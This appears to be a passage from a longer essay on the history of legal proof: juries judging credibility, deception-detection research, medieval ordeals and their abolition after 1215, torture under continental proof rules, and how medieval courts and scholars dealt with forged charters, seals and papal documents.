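Criminal defendants were the last to be allowed to testify, partly because opponents feared that the right would become a duty in practice, since jurors would hold a defendant's silence against him. In the United States, Maine let defendants testify in 1864, but Georgia did not until the 1960s.

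### The jury as lie detector

After these reforms, jurors had to choose between two people who had sworn to opposite things, which earlier juries had mostly avoided. Fisher (1997), in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector*, argues that courts long avoided such conflicts, and then handed them to the jury, because they need the public to accept their verdicts. While people believed that God compelled a sworn witness to tell the truth, the oath secured that acceptance, and two sworn witnesses contradicting each other would have exposed its weakness to everyone in the room. So the prosecution's witnesses swore, the defence's did not, and a jury in doubt could prefer the sworn side.

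Fisher argues that as the oath became a weaker guarantee of truth, courts came to rely on the jury's secrecy instead. Jurors deliberate in private and never have to explain whom they disbelieved, and appeal courts will not reconsider the jurors' view of a witness. A prosecutor can bring a case on one person's sworn word and leave the jury to decide whether it is true. Fisher thinks this arrangement hides mistakes more than it prevents them.

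The dates fit his account, and so does the preamble to the 1843 Act, under which the people who decide a case should hear all the facts and judge the witnesses' credibility for themselves. But the dates would look much the same if legislators had accepted Bentham's point that excluding witnesses lost too much evidence. Fisher thinks the biggest changes came from events outside the courts, not from a conviction that juries were good at spotting lies. American courts relaxed their limits on children's testimony in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which the usual explanation, the rise of cross-examination, does not fully explain. In *Witnesses for the State*, Savarese (2024) credits the child protection movement.

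Jurors have to judge whether witnesses are lying, and most people are bad at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would usually give. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies, so they believed the other 53 per cent of the lies. The likelihood ratio when such a judge believes a speaker is therefore 0.61 divided by 0.53, or about 1.15, which moves a juror from even odds to about 54 per cent. By comparison, Agnes's gate video still had a ratio of 9 after anyone with a grudge could fake one.

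This matters if, as Cheng expects, jurors come to believe a recording about as much as they believe the witness who vouches for it. A witness's word is still some evidence, because perjury is a crime and most people have no reason to commit it, but watching him testify does little to help jurors judge whether he is telling the truth.

### Reading a face and checking a story

Blackstone praised the English habit of questioning witnesses aloud in open court for two reasons. The first was that jurors could watch the witness and learn as much from how an answer was given as from what it said. The evidence is against him on this. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, gave 246 people eight short accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented, as video, sound or transcript. Seeing the speaker made no significant difference to how well people judged which accounts were true.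 The paper also cites a review of 158 supposed signs of lying, nearly three quarters of which had no connection with it. Watching can also do harm. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which is unfair to an honest witness who is muddled or frightened.

Blackstone's other reason was that sudden questions from the judge, the jurors and the lawyers "sift out the truth" better than a prepared list. Experiments are much less informative about this. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, the typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and fewer than one sample in ten had the person judging the statement also talk with the speaker. Jurors may hear a witness for hours, compare his testimony with other evidence, and then discuss him. If eleven people each judged correctly 54 per cent of the time, and independently, a majority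 vote would be right about 61 per cent of the time. Jurors are not independent, since they watch the same witness and share wrong ideas about liars, but the *National Law Review* reports that groups detected lies better than individuals in experiments by Klein and Epley.

The best argument for cross-examination is that it lets jurors judge testimony without relying on a witness's face. Suppose Ralph says he bought the mare at market. Agnes's lawyer asks which day it was, what he paid, who stood at the next stall and how he got the mare home. A stallholder, a toll-book or a phone record might contradict any of his answers, and a juror who sees that the toll-book for that day lists no bay mare needs no opinion about Ralph's manner. Even without outside records, questions draw out the detail and contradictions that separate liars from honest people better than gestures do. Bogaard and colleagues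 note that methods which score the content of a statement have reached about 70 per cent accuracy.

John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, overstated the value of cross-examination when he called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", because pressure sways honest witnesses too. The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne found in 2003 that young children questioned in the style of a cross-examination changed many of their answers, including correct ones. Adults are presumably harder to sway, but a skilled lawyer can make a truthful person look confused, and a party who cannot afford a lawyer may get no useful cross-examination.

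A machine is not an easy substitute. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, people working alone judged 46 per cent of statements correctly and an algorithm judged 67 per cent. The algorithm caught about four lies in five, but it also flagged nearly half of the true statements, so it was only about 1.7 times as likely to flag a lie as a true statement. Yet when it flagged a lie, people who had chosen to consult it accused the speaker 85 per cent of the time. Without it, people accused only 19 per cent of speakers, although half were lying. Jurors who treated such a score as proof would convict people on very little evidence, so courts have good reason to stay as wary of it as most are of the polygraph.

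Diamantis and colleagues hope the same adversarial testing can handle disputed recordings. It should work fairly well when the person vouching for a gate video has to answer questions whose answers can be checked, such as who had the camera's password and when she first watched the footage. It is weakest when the whole case is one person's word against another's and there is no outside evidence to check either story against.

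## Ordeals: what replaced them after the Church withdrew in 1215

Courts reserved the ordeal for cases that oaths could not settle. Typically nobody had seen the crime, and the suspect was a serf, a foreigner or a man whose reputation was too bad for his oath to count. Priests ran the ordeal, and in 1215 the Church told them to stop blessing the iron and water used in it. English judges eventually asked juries to decide these cases instead. Courts in much of continental Europe relied on a rule of proof so strict that, according to the legal historian John Langbein, it led them to torture suspects.

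### Three days with the priest

In tenth-century England, King Æthelstan's rules, quoted in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof*, required a man facing the ordeal of hot iron to go to the priest three days beforehand, live on bread, water, salt and herbs, and attend mass each day. On the day of the ordeal he took communion and swore that he was innocent, so a guilty man had to lie to God at the altar before he touched the iron.

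*Ordeals*, a 2012 paper by the economist Leeson, quotes the English instructions for the hot-iron ordeal. Once the priest had brought the fire into the church, only he and Ralph, the accused, could go in. Two men from each side then entered to check that the iron was hot enough, and equal numbers from both sides lined the walls. Nobody could tend the fire after the blessing began, and the iron lay on the coals until the last prayer. It weighed one pound, or three for a grave charge. The priest sprinkled Ralph's hand with holy water before he carried the iron. On the third day, the priest unwrapped the hand and decided whether it was clean or foul.

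The priest had a lot of discretion here. He was alone with the fire at the start, and he could make the last prayer as long as he liked. Almost any burn festers a little, and no rule defined how much made it "foul", so somebody had to decide. A historian interviewed for the BBC's *Trial by ordeal* explains that the test was how the wound had healed, so a man with a burned hand could still pass.

The water test left less to the priest's judgment. Under a Carolingian rule, officials tied a knot in the rope at a set distance from the suspect's body and lowered him gently, and to pass he had to sink as far as the knot. No rule fixed how long he had to stay there. *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals* (Baldwin 1961) collects the complaints of Peter the Chanter, a Paris theologian who died in 1197. Peter reported arguments over whether a man's hair had to go under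 too. Suspects could learn to breathe out and sink. One father, who had to defend his inheritance by putting a son through the test, told Peter that he had first tried all his sons in private and picked one who was certain to pass.

### How many passed

The best set of ordeal results comes from Várad in Hungary, now Oradea in Romania, where clergy kept a register of hot-iron cases between 1208 and 1235. For England, Margaret Kerr, Richard Forsyth and Michael Plyley searched the royal courts' plea rolls from 1194 to 1219 and found 19 people whose results the clerks had recorded. Leeson reports both sets of figures.

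| Record | Test | Completed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Várad, 1208–1235 | Hot iron | 208 | 130 (62.5 per cent) |
| English plea rolls, 1194–1219 | Cold water | 16 | 14 |
| English plea rolls, 1194–1219 | Hot iron | 3 | 3 |

The Várad register has another 100 cases that stopped early. In 75 the parties settled, and in 25 the accuser withdrew, sometimes after the accused had carried the iron but before anyone unwrapped the hand. Other English records can't be used to estimate success rates. The Library of Congress (2022) counts more than twenty ordeals in the royal treasury's accounts for 1166, but the treasury had a reason to note only the failures, which brought it money.

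The pass rates do not prove that priests rigged the test, as Leeson thinks they do. He argues that either most priests did not know how to heat iron or they were deliberately cooling it for people they thought innocent. But the test was how the hand healed, so the 130 people who passed may still have been burned. A historian cited in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* suggests that convention kept the iron hot but bearable for everybody, in which case a priest could get these results without forming any view of the suspect. Many of the accused may also have been innocent. English juries of the next century, which had no ordeal to rig, acquitted most of the people they tried for felony.

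The water results are even easier to explain. Kerr and her colleagues estimated that a lean man had about an 80 per cent chance of sinking, which counted as passing, and a lean woman about 40 per cent. If 16 lean men went into the water and nobody interfered, 14 or more would sink about 35 per cent of the time. Since a lean man was as likely to sink if he was guilty as if he was innocent, the test had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning the result was no evidence either way.

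The judges who chose the test may have known this. The English rolls record 91 ordeals between 1194 and 1208, of which 84 involved men. Judges sent at least 79 of the men to the water and all seven women to the iron. Kerr and her colleagues read the English ordeal as a way of showing mercy, and the pattern supports that reading, because most women would have floated. But seven women are a small sample, and modesty would also explain why judges did not tie women up and lower them into a pond.

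### Doubts before 1215

William Rufus, king of England from 1087 to 1100, had fifty men tried by hot iron for taking his deer. All fifty passed, their hands clean on the third day. According to the monk Eadmer, William said, "God a just judge? Perish the man who after this believes so", and swore to judge such cases himself in future. Henry II showed the same doubt less openly when he banished men who had passed the water test.

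Churchmen had disagreed about ordeals for much longer. Agobard, archbishop of Lyon, attacked them before 840, and Pope Stephen V condemned ordeals by iron and water in the 880s. But several later popes allowed them in particular cases, and Baldwin shows that the Church's lawyers struggled to reconcile the texts. Ivo, bishop of Chartres, who died in 1115, wrote five letters against ordeals and four permitting them.

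Peter the Chanter firmly opposed ordeals. He argued that an ordeal demands a miracle on request, and the Bible forbids people to put God to the test. He asked why, if the method worked, the Church did not choose its popes by lot or convert unbelievers with a single trial of the hot iron. He also pointed out that when three men had to carry the same iron in turn, the last had the best chance because the iron had cooled.

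He collected cases in which the truth came out after the ordeal. Pope Alexander III lost a precious vessel and made a suspect carry the hot iron. The man failed and had to pay, and then the vessel turned up with the real thief. In another case, two English pilgrims parted on their way home from Jerusalem, and the one who got back first was accused of murdering the other. He failed the water test and was hanged shortly before his companion came home. These are a campaigner's stories and don't show how often ordeals were wrong, but the companion's return showed that the water test could condemn an innocent man.

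Refusing an ordeal was dangerous for the accused. A man charged with murder asked Peter whether he should take the water test, and Peter advised him to refuse. The man followed this advice and was hanged.

### What canon 18 did

The Fourth Lateran Council, a gathering of bishops under Pope Innocent III, dealt with ordeals in a rule about keeping clergy away from bloodshed. IntraText's *Canon 18* forbids clerics to pass or carry out death sentences, write the letters that order them, or perform surgery that involves burning or cutting. Near the end, it also forbids anyone to bless an ordeal by hot or cold water or hot iron. It did not forbid lay judges to continue using the hot iron, and Pope Honorius III extended the ban to their courts only in 1222. It also did not reopen cases that ordeals had already decided.

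Baldwin thinks Peter the Chanter may have been Innocent's source for the idea of ending ordeals by forbidding priests to bless them. Innocent studied in Paris in the 1180s, when Peter was at the height of his career, and both men linked ordeals to bloodshed and objected to priests taking part in them. There is no record that they met. Peter certainly saw that a ban on blessing would be enough to end ordeals, since he held that there could be none without priests.

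He was mostly right. According to Leeson's list, Denmark gave up ordeals in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230, and the last known French mention is from 1218. Ordeals lasted longer in Germany, Poland, Croatia and Hungary, where some clergy ignored the council. The Várad register continues for twenty years after the ban. The council also renewed older prohibitions on trial by battle, but these fights didn't require a priest, and English courts staged them into the fifteenth century. People also kept using the cold-water ordeal on suspected witches, known as "swimming" them, into the seventeenth century.

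### England: prison, exile or a promise

English judges had already set out on circuit when the king's council wrote to them in January 1219. The council explained that the Roman Church had prohibited the judgment of fire and water, and that nobody had yet settled what to do with people accused of robbery, murder or arson. For the time being, the judges were to sort suspects by the seriousness of the charge:

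- People under suspicion of the gravest crimes were to stay in prison, in conditions that would not endanger life or limb.
- Those accused of middling crimes, who would earlier have gone to the ordeal, were to leave the kingdom for good.
- Those accused of lesser crimes were to find sureties for their good behaviour.

The council left everything else to the judges' discretion.

These instructions did not mention juries and gave no new way of finding out who was guilty. A man who in 1214 had perhaps a four in five chance of passing the water ordeal by sinking and going home could now face exile, or prison with no release date, though no court had found him guilty.

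The judges already had local men before them, who named suspects under Henry II's rules, and they began asking such men whether the suspect had done it. Hugh the Large, accused of hiding stolen horses in 1220, was among the first to accept this kind of trial. The change was smaller than it looks, because neighbours' opinion had long decided who was sent to the ordeal by water, and now it also decided what happened to them. Like the ordeal, the jurors gave an answer without reasons. They could also be the same people who had made the accusation, and Parliament did not let a defendant object to a trial juror on that ground until 1352.

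Judges were uneasy about hanging a man on his neighbours' word if he had not agreed to be judged by it, so a defendant had to consent to a jury trial, or "put himself upon the country". When one man refused in 1221, judges on circuit called a second jury, of twenty-four knights, and hanged him when the knights also found him guilty. A statute of 1275 instead ordered that notorious felons who refused trial be held in a "strong and hard" prison to pressure them into agreeing. At first prisoners were kept on bare ground with little food. By the fifteenth century gaolers were piling weights on the prisoner's chest until he agreed to trial or died.

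Some prisoners chose to be pressed to death rather than plead, because a convicted felon forfeited his goods, while a man who died untried left them to his family. Margaret Clitherow of York, accused in 1586 of sheltering Catholic priests, refused to plead and died under the weights, reportedly to spare her children from having to testify. Parliament ended the practice in 1772 by treating a refusal to plead as a conviction. In 1827 it told courts to enter a plea of not guilty instead and hold the trial.

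### The Continent: two eyewitnesses or a confession

Continental courts had a different replacement available in Roman law. Professors at Bologna had taught for decades that full proof meant documents or two good witnesses, and that a single witness made only partial proof. Azo, writing there in about 1205, held that a criminal court must acquit if it lacked full proof, because it was better to let the guilty escape than to punish the innocent.

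Few judges were content to do that with a man whom everyone believed guilty. Between 1204 and 1207, the theologian Robert of Courson, a student of Peter the Chanter, considered the case of a powerful man with a reputation for heresy. Nobody dared to testify against the man, and he could easily find a hundred oath-helpers. Robert said the bishop could either lock him up on bread and water until he confessed or somebody came forward, or let him take the ordeal if he asked for it. Canon 18 removed the second option. In another canon, printed in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Twelfth Ecumenical Council*, the same council told church superiors to inquire for themselves into persistent reports of wrongdoing by clergy, so a case no longer needed a private accuser.

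In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), Langbein argued that people had accepted the ordeal because they believed God gave the answer, and that lawyers persuaded them to accept human judges by promising that a judge would have almost no discretion. He could condemn a person to death or mutilation only on the testimony of two eyewitnesses or on a confession. Circumstantial evidence did not count as full proof, however strong it was. If a witness saw Ralph run from a barn with a bloody knife and a dead man was lying inside, the court could not convict Ralph without a confession, because nobody had seen the blow.

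Few serious crimes have two eyewitnesses, so judges needed confessions, and they used torture to get them. The law tried to limit the harm. A judge needed partial proof, such as one eyewitness or strong circumstantial evidence, before he could order torture. He was supposed to ask for details that only the culprit would know, and the suspect had to repeat the confession later, away from the torture chamber. But a suspect who took it back could face torture again, so the repeated confession was worth little. An innocent man in pain will also agree to details that the judge lets slip during questioning.

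Langbein's account explains why courts wanted torture better than it explains where the witness rule and torture came from. The witness rule was older than 1215, as Azo's teaching shows, and the Roman law books that the professors used also described torture. Robert's bread and water is still good evidence for Langbein's account, because it shows a churchman turning to pressure when proof ran out. The places where ordeals lingered would be a useful test. If Langbein is right, torture should have become routine later there than in northern Italy.

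England fits his account fairly well. A jury could convict on any evidence that persuaded it, so ordinary English courts did not need confessions. The Crown used torture mostly between 1540 and 1640, and needed special warrants to do so. English prisons also pressed prisoners under weights, but this was meant to make them consent to a trial rather than to confess.

Langbein also argued that eighteenth-century rulers could abolish torture because their courts no longer depended on it. Judges could by then send people to the galleys or the workhouse on strong but incomplete evidence. If he is right, the criticisms of writers such as Voltaire mattered less to abolition than the lowering of the standard of proof.

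### Why ordeals ended, and whether they worked

Historians in the 1970s began to ask what ordeals had done for the people who used them. Rebecca Colman (1974) and Peter Brown (1975) saw ordeals as a way for a small community to reach agreement. The fasting and the three-day wait gave tempers time to cool, and if a burned hand was neither clearly clean nor clearly infected, people could interpret it to fit what most of them already thought. On this view, ordeals faded as kings and officials took over from neighbours. Paul Hyams (1981) also linked ordeals to close communities and argued that they were weakening before the 1215 council. He stressed the pressure that the ritual put on the accused, which might well lead a guilty man to confess or settle.

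Robert Bartlett disagreed in *Trial by Fire and Water* (1986). He saw ordeals as a last resort that kings and lords promoted. People used them because they believed in them, though there were always doubters. He argued that ordeals ended because reforming clergy decided the practice was wrong and had the authority to stop it.

The dates support Bartlett. If social change had been gradually ending ordeals, they should have become rarer before 1215, and at different speeds in different places. Some Italian towns show signs of this, but English judges were still ordering ordeals regularly before the council and stopped within four years of it. Ordeals survived where priests went on blessing them. Brown and Colman better explain how results came about. The best support for their account would be records showing that suspects with bad local reputations failed more often than others, but 19 English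 results are too few to tell. Community agreement could also be brutal to outsiders. A Jewish chronicler quoted in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* describes Christians at Blois in 1171 arranging a water test so that it supported a false accusation against a Jew. The case ended with the burning of about thirty Jews.

Leeson makes the strongest claim, that ordeals did separate the guilty from the innocent. Suppose Agnes accuses Ralph, and failing the ordeal would cost him ten shillings while settling with her would cost four. If he is guilty and believes God will expose him, he settles. If he is innocent, he expects God to protect him and takes the test. The priest can therefore infer that anyone who goes ahead is innocent, and he makes sure the iron is cool enough not to burn him.

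Doubt complicates this. Suppose Ralph thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that God decides the result. If priests pass everyone, a guilty Ralph expects to lose only two shillings by taking the test, so he takes it. To deter him, priests must fail more than one in four people, or the guilty will not settle, but fewer than one in two, or the innocent will settle too. If Ralph does not believe at all, guilt makes no difference to what he expects, so the priest can learn nothing from his choice. Leeson can thus explain why ordeals collapsed when the Church disowned them. He adds that Charlemagne's laws let Jews answer charges with witnesses and an oath instead of undergoing an ordeal.

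Bartlett's account predicts both of those facts as well as Leeson's does, so they give no reason to prefer either. The failures at Várad are harder for Leeson to explain. If only innocent people took the test, the clergy there condemned 78 of 208 innocent people. At Ralph's prices, priests who failed no more people than they had to would reach that rate only if suspects thought there was about a 4 per cent chance that God would judge them through the test, yet Leeson says that belief was strong. He could reply that settling cost more. If it cost seven shillings, the chance suspects would have to assign rises to about 52 per cent. He also allows that some guilty people took the test, but the more who did, the less well it separated the guilty from the innocent.

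The theory fits England less well, because a man whom twelve neighbours had named to the king's judges usually had no private accuser to pay off. In a reply on the History News Network's *Just one long ordeal?*, a medievalist says more bluntly that Leeson's basic assumptions are easily shown to be false. The part of his theory most likely to survive is the claim he shares with Hyams, that fear of the ritual made some guilty people settle, which does not require priests to have rigged anything. The 75 settlements at Várad could help test this claim. They would support both men if the accused usually paid the accuser, and count against them if accusers often paid to get out of charges they could not prove.

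## Written documents: seals, duplicate copies, registers and notaries

Parchment documents gradually took over much of the role of oaths in disputes over land and debt, although few people in England trusted them at first. When Earl Warenne made a gift to Lewes Priory in 1147, the bishop of Winchester cut hair from the heads of the earl and his brother in front of the altar, and the priory kept the hair as evidence. Other donors handed over a knife with a broken blade. According to *The Signature in Law*, judges under Henry II began to disregard objects offered as evidence unless they were sealed writings.

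### From memory to parchment

Michael Clanchy, in *From Memory to Written Record* (2013), traced this change from the Norman Conquest of 1066 to the death of Edward I in 1307. In the eleventh century, people who needed to know who owned a field asked the oldest men in the district. Even communities that had charters rarely looked at them. About 2,000 charters and writs (short royal letters) survive from Anglo-Saxon England, including forgeries, compared with tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. Clanchy estimated that clerks may have written eight million charters in the thirteenth century for smallholders and serfs alone.

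He thought record-making starts with distrust. The new Norman rulers wanted everything in writing, and churchmen and then laymen kept records in self-defence. Under Edward I, the king's lawyers demanded to know by what right lords held their privileges, and argued that only a specific written grant was sufficient. Few families had one, so the demand threatened nearly all the great lords. In the 1290s the government backed down and accepted rights held since "time out of mind". Had it persisted, honest families without charters would have lost privileges that a neighbour could have kept with a good forgery.

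### Forging for land they held, and land they did not

Clanchy called the century after 1066 the greatest period of forgery in England, because the old abbeys had to convince the Normans of their ancient rights. In his view, the abbeys were often restating a true claim in a form that the new courts would accept. Proving that a charter was forged would therefore not by itself settle who owned the land. Historians have judged 44 of the 164 surviving charters in the name of Edward the Confessor to be forged and 64 to be genuine. They cannot decide about the other 56, so the share of forgeries is between 27 and 61 per cent.

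*The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* looks at smaller and newer religious houses, where this explanation fits less well. Breamore, a poor priory founded in Hampshire in the 1130s, forged a charter of Henry I that listed its supposed possessions. Nearly all of these were disputed, and rivals held the main ones. The priory then seems to have shown the forgery to Henry II's clerks as a model. They removed a clause confirming all future gifts, a kind Henry I's scribes never wrote, and issued the rest as a genuine royal charter.

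Breamore never won a lawsuit with its forgery, but it did gain from it. In 1164 Henry II asked the abbot of Reading to let the priory have a disputed church in return for five pounds of incense a year. Breamore lost another church, at Sopley, to Christchurch Priory, but received forty pounds of wax a year in compensation. Christchurch forged royal charters of its own to use against Breamore. History Today's *Forging Ahead*, a review of a book on earlier forgeries, reports a similar pattern in which rival houses seldom challenged a forgery and instead responded with one of their own.

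Laymen also forged charters. In the early 1170s the prior of Buckland in Somerset killed the priory's steward, which put the priory's land at risk of forfeiture to the king. The founder, William of Earley, apparently replaced his original grant with a charter that gave the land to his uncle, an archdeacon. The king never took the land. This reading rests on the charter's odd wording, because the original grant is lost. The essay covers only a few southern houses. It shows that some forgers had weak claims, but nobody knows how many.

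### Seals and witnesses

A seal is a lump of wax stamped with an engraved metal die and attached to a document. People could compare a doubtful impression with one that everyone accepted. To fake a seal, a forger needed a good impression to copy and an engraver, who might reveal the forgery. Edward the Confessor is the only person in his reign known to have had a seal for authenticating documents. By Edward I's reign, a statute required even serfs to have one.

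The monks of Westminster Abbey forged sealed charters in two ways. They used at least five false dies, two for Edward the Confessor and one each for William the Conqueror, Henry I and Stephen. They also took a real impression of Henry I's seal and fixed it to a forged charter. At about the same time, Abbot Ralph of St Albans found an unfinished die on the workbench of his monastery's goldsmith and dismissed his prior over it. Anyone who got hold of the real die could seal whatever he liked, and digital signatures have the same weakness.

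The busiest Westminster forger carefully copied royal clerks by cutting the parchment to leave a strip for the seal and a thinner one for tying up the folded letter. He also used an old-fashioned letter g to make his work look ancient, but he put it into forged Latin letters from William the Conqueror, and genuine ones do not have it. He ruled lines on the back of the parchment, while royal clerks usually wrote freehand. His wax was red-brown when most seals were white, and he attached most of his Edward seals upside down. These habits are obvious to a historian comparing dozens of his forgeries, but a court that saw only one had little chance of noticing them.

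A list of witnesses gave the court people to question. A forger had to choose names that suited the date, preferably of people who were dead or far away. He could copy a whole list from a genuine charter, and after a generation the witnesses on an honest list were dead too. Deeds also often name the place where the parties made them. The University of Nottingham notes that this could expose a forgery if one party was known to have been somewhere else.

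A 1285 statute gave merchants a different safeguard by having them record debts before the mayor of London or a similar official. A designated clerk wrote the bond in handwriting its readers knew and copied the debt into a roll.

### The indented copy and the one the king kept

The chirograph, a document made in two matching copies, goes back to the ninth century or earlier. Suppose Agnes lets Ralph a meadow for ten shillings a year. A clerk writes the agreement twice on one sheet, writes the word *cirographum* between the copies, and cuts through the word in a wavy or toothed line. Agnes and Ralph each take the half that bears the other's seal. If Ralph scrapes out "ten" on his half and writes "two", Agnes can produce hers, and the edges will fit but the figures will differ.

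The chirograph's weakness was that somebody could lose or steal a half. In 1202 Gilbert le Gode told the king's judges that he could not produce his chirograph because his son-in-law had broken into his house and carried it off. A few years earlier, Hugh of Worcester had denied that the court ever made one in his case. He lost because the judges who had been there remembered it, but that remedy would work only while those judges were alive.

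The Lincoln Record Society's *Final Concords of the County of Lincoln 1244-1272* (1920), which reports both cases, suggests that some earlier loss or denial led to a reform. A note on a chirograph dated 15 July 1195 records that it was the first made in three parts, with the third for the king's treasury. Clerks wrote this copy across the foot of the sheet. Lawyers called the agreement a fine, from "final concord", so these copies were called feet of fines. With the third copy, Ralph would have to alter the treasury's part as well as Agnes's.

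The third copy was so useful that people staged lawsuits to get one. The buyer sued the seller, who conceded by arrangement, and the court recorded their bargain. Phillips (2012), in *A Short Introduction to Feet of Fines*, counts at least 400 such agreements a year through most of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The practice continued until 1833. The agreement had the force of law, and a wife who joined in a sale could not easily undo it later, because judges were supposed to ask her in private whether she consented.

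A safe copy could still record something untrue. In 1316 Walter Wylayn acknowledged in court that a house in Lincoln, where Gilbert de Thrysk was living, would belong to Hugh le Tygheler after Gilbert's death. Gilbert came to court that October and said that the house had been a marriage gift to him and his wife Cicely. Hugh had no answer and got nothing. If Gilbert had not come to court, the treasury might have preserved a false statement for centuries. In the mid-thirteenth century, outsiders usually had only fifteen days to object, which was hard on anyone who lived far away or was travelling. Stored copies could also be damaged. One Lincolnshire packet in the National Archives is labelled "Remains of fines of Lincoln. Hen. 4. eaten by rats."

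### Registers and notaries

Enrolment worked in much the same way. A clerk copied a deed into a roll kept by a court or a town, where the surrounding entries made it hard for a forger to add a false one later. It was easier to bring the clerk a false deed to copy, much as Breamore had done with Henry II. From 1536 Parliament required one common kind of land sale to be enrolled within six months. Lawyers got round this by having the seller grant the buyer a short lease and then release the remaining interest, because neither step needed enrolling. Families liked the privacy, but a buyer had no sure way to find out whether the seller had already sold or mortgaged the land.

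In much of continental Europe, people took their agreements to a notary, a licensed official who wrote the deed, named the witnesses and usually kept a note of it in his own register. Each notary also drew a personal mark. The University of Nottingham holds one that William Brodhed drew in the diocese of York in 1518. A forger might copy a notary's mark, but he could not easily add a matching entry to the notary's register. The system was much weaker against a dishonest notary, who could write both a false deed and a matching entry. Notaries were uncommon in England outside church business, because anyone with a seal could authenticate his own documents.

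### Justinian's Armenian deed

Roman emperors had faced the same problem six centuries earlier. In June 538 Justinian issued a law, Novel 73, about a deed from Armenia. A comparison of the handwriting suggested that the deed was forged, but the witnesses then came forward and acknowledged their signatures, and the court accepted it as genuine. Justinian explained that a man's handwriting can change when he is old and his hand shakes, or even when he uses a new pen and ink.

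Justinian's remedy was to add evidence from another source. According to *The Enactments of Justinian*, translated by Scott (1932), anyone lending money or leaving goods for safe keeping should have at least three trustworthy witnesses, and an agreement with someone who could not write needed five. If the handwriting contradicted the sworn witnesses, Justinian preferred the witnesses but left the decision to the judge. Handwriting could still be compared as a last resort, but the party who asked for this had to swear that he had no other proof and was not acting in bad faith. People could avoid most of these requirements by filing the document in a public registry.

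The law did not apply to past agreements, to the countryside or to contracts worth up to a pound of gold. A pound made 72 gold coins, several years' earnings for a labourer, so most ordinary bargains were exempt. This spared poorer people the expense but left them without the protection. Historians use Scott's English translation with caution. *Conjectures and criticism in Book 1 of the Codex Justinianus* calls his translation of Justinian's Code "notoriously unreliable", and his Novel 73 seems at one point to call on a dead notary to take an oath.

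### Certified witnesses in Islamic courts

The Qur'an tells people to write down their debts and to call witnesses. Most Muslim jurists concluded that the witnesses were the proof and the document only helped them remember, because one person's handwriting can look like another's. This could make it hard for a merchant to prove a debt years later in another town.

Judges therefore investigated the character of would-be witnesses and certified those who passed. Certified witnesses signed contracts for a fee and testified if a dispute arose. Jurists wrote books of model contracts, worded to leave opponents no loopholes. Many jurists in the Maliki school, which was dominant in North Africa and Muslim Spain, also let living witnesses identify a dead witness's handwriting. A forger now had to corrupt witnesses whose income depended on the judge's good opinion. Some witnesses took bribes anyway,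 and judges dismissed those they caught.

The preference for speech also affected how courts kept records. *The Signature in Law* describes the historian Iris Agmon's study of the Jaffa court from 1865 to 1890, where scribes copied documents into the register word for word and tried to imitate the shape of the text, including its signatures and seals. Agmon suggests they wanted to preserve a trace of what the author had said aloud in court. They may also have wanted a copy that was easy to check against the original. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s repeated that writing alone was not proof, but let judges rely on official registers that were safe from tampering.

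### Detecting a forgery

Papal letters were worth forging because they could decide lawsuits and appointments hundreds of miles from Rome. Innocent III, who became pope in 1198, soon learned of forgers working in Rome and wrote to bishops about their methods. Some attached a false lead seal. Others drew the cord out of a genuine seal and attached the seal to a new letter, or scraped words off a genuine letter and wrote in different ones. Innocent told bishops to compare the seal with a genuine one, look for damage around the cord and check the parchment for erasures. He also told them to check the form of address. Popes addressed bishops as "brother" and everyone else, kings included, as "son", so a letter that called an archbishop "son" was false. Forgers who read this advice could also use it to avoid such mistakes.

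The Donation of Constantine, the most famous forgery of the Middle Ages, had no original to inspect. In it, the first Christian emperor appears to give Pope Sylvester the city of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine in Historical Context, 1439–40* (Renna, 2014) dates the forgery to between about 757 and 800. The scholar Nicholas of Cusa questioned it in the 1430s, but Boba remarks that Lorenzo Valla usually gets the credit. Valla had a motive to find the document false, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope for control of Naples.

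One test in Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1440, translated 1922) requires only the document and a few dates. The Donation supposedly dates from a few days after Constantine's baptism in Rome. It gives the pope authority over the four great eastern bishoprics and names Constantinople as one of them. Later in the text, Constantine announces that he will build a city named after himself in the province of "Byzantia". Valla reasoned that a city not yet built could not have had a bishop or even its name. He added that Byzantium was a town, not a province. Constantine began the city in 324, and its bishop gained his high rank decades later.

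Valla also mocked the forger's Latin. The document uses *phrygium* for a tiara and *banna* for banners, words that he thought nobody in Constantine's time would have used. This evidence is weaker because the text survived only in copies, and a copyist could have introduced late words. If a copyist of a genuine grant would introduce a given late word one time in ten, and an eighth-century forger would use it half the time, the word has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of forgery. Three such words would give a ratio of 125 if they were independent, but one careless copyist could have introduced all three. The mistake about Constantinople is much harder to blame on a copyist, because he would have had to add a whole claim about the city's rank.

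Some of Valla's objections were wrong. He scoffed at a golden diadem, saying that diadems were made of cloth, yet coins from later in Constantine's reign show him in a jewelled one. Valla's best evidence from outside the text was his argument that whoever ruled Rome issued money, and nobody had ever seen a coin of Pope Sylvester. The popes did not give up any land when the Donation was exposed. They had held their territory for centuries and had other grants to rely on, and they ruled much of central Italy until the nineteenth century.

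Valla had discredited one document. *De re diplomatica* (1681), by the French Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon, went further and set out rules for judging any charter. Six years earlier the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch had cast doubt on the oldest Frankish charters, including those of a famous Benedictine abbey. Mabillon responded by collecting charters whose authenticity was not in dispute and recording their writing material, script, wording, dating, signatures and seals. Scholars could then compare a doubtful charter with genuine ones from the same period and office.

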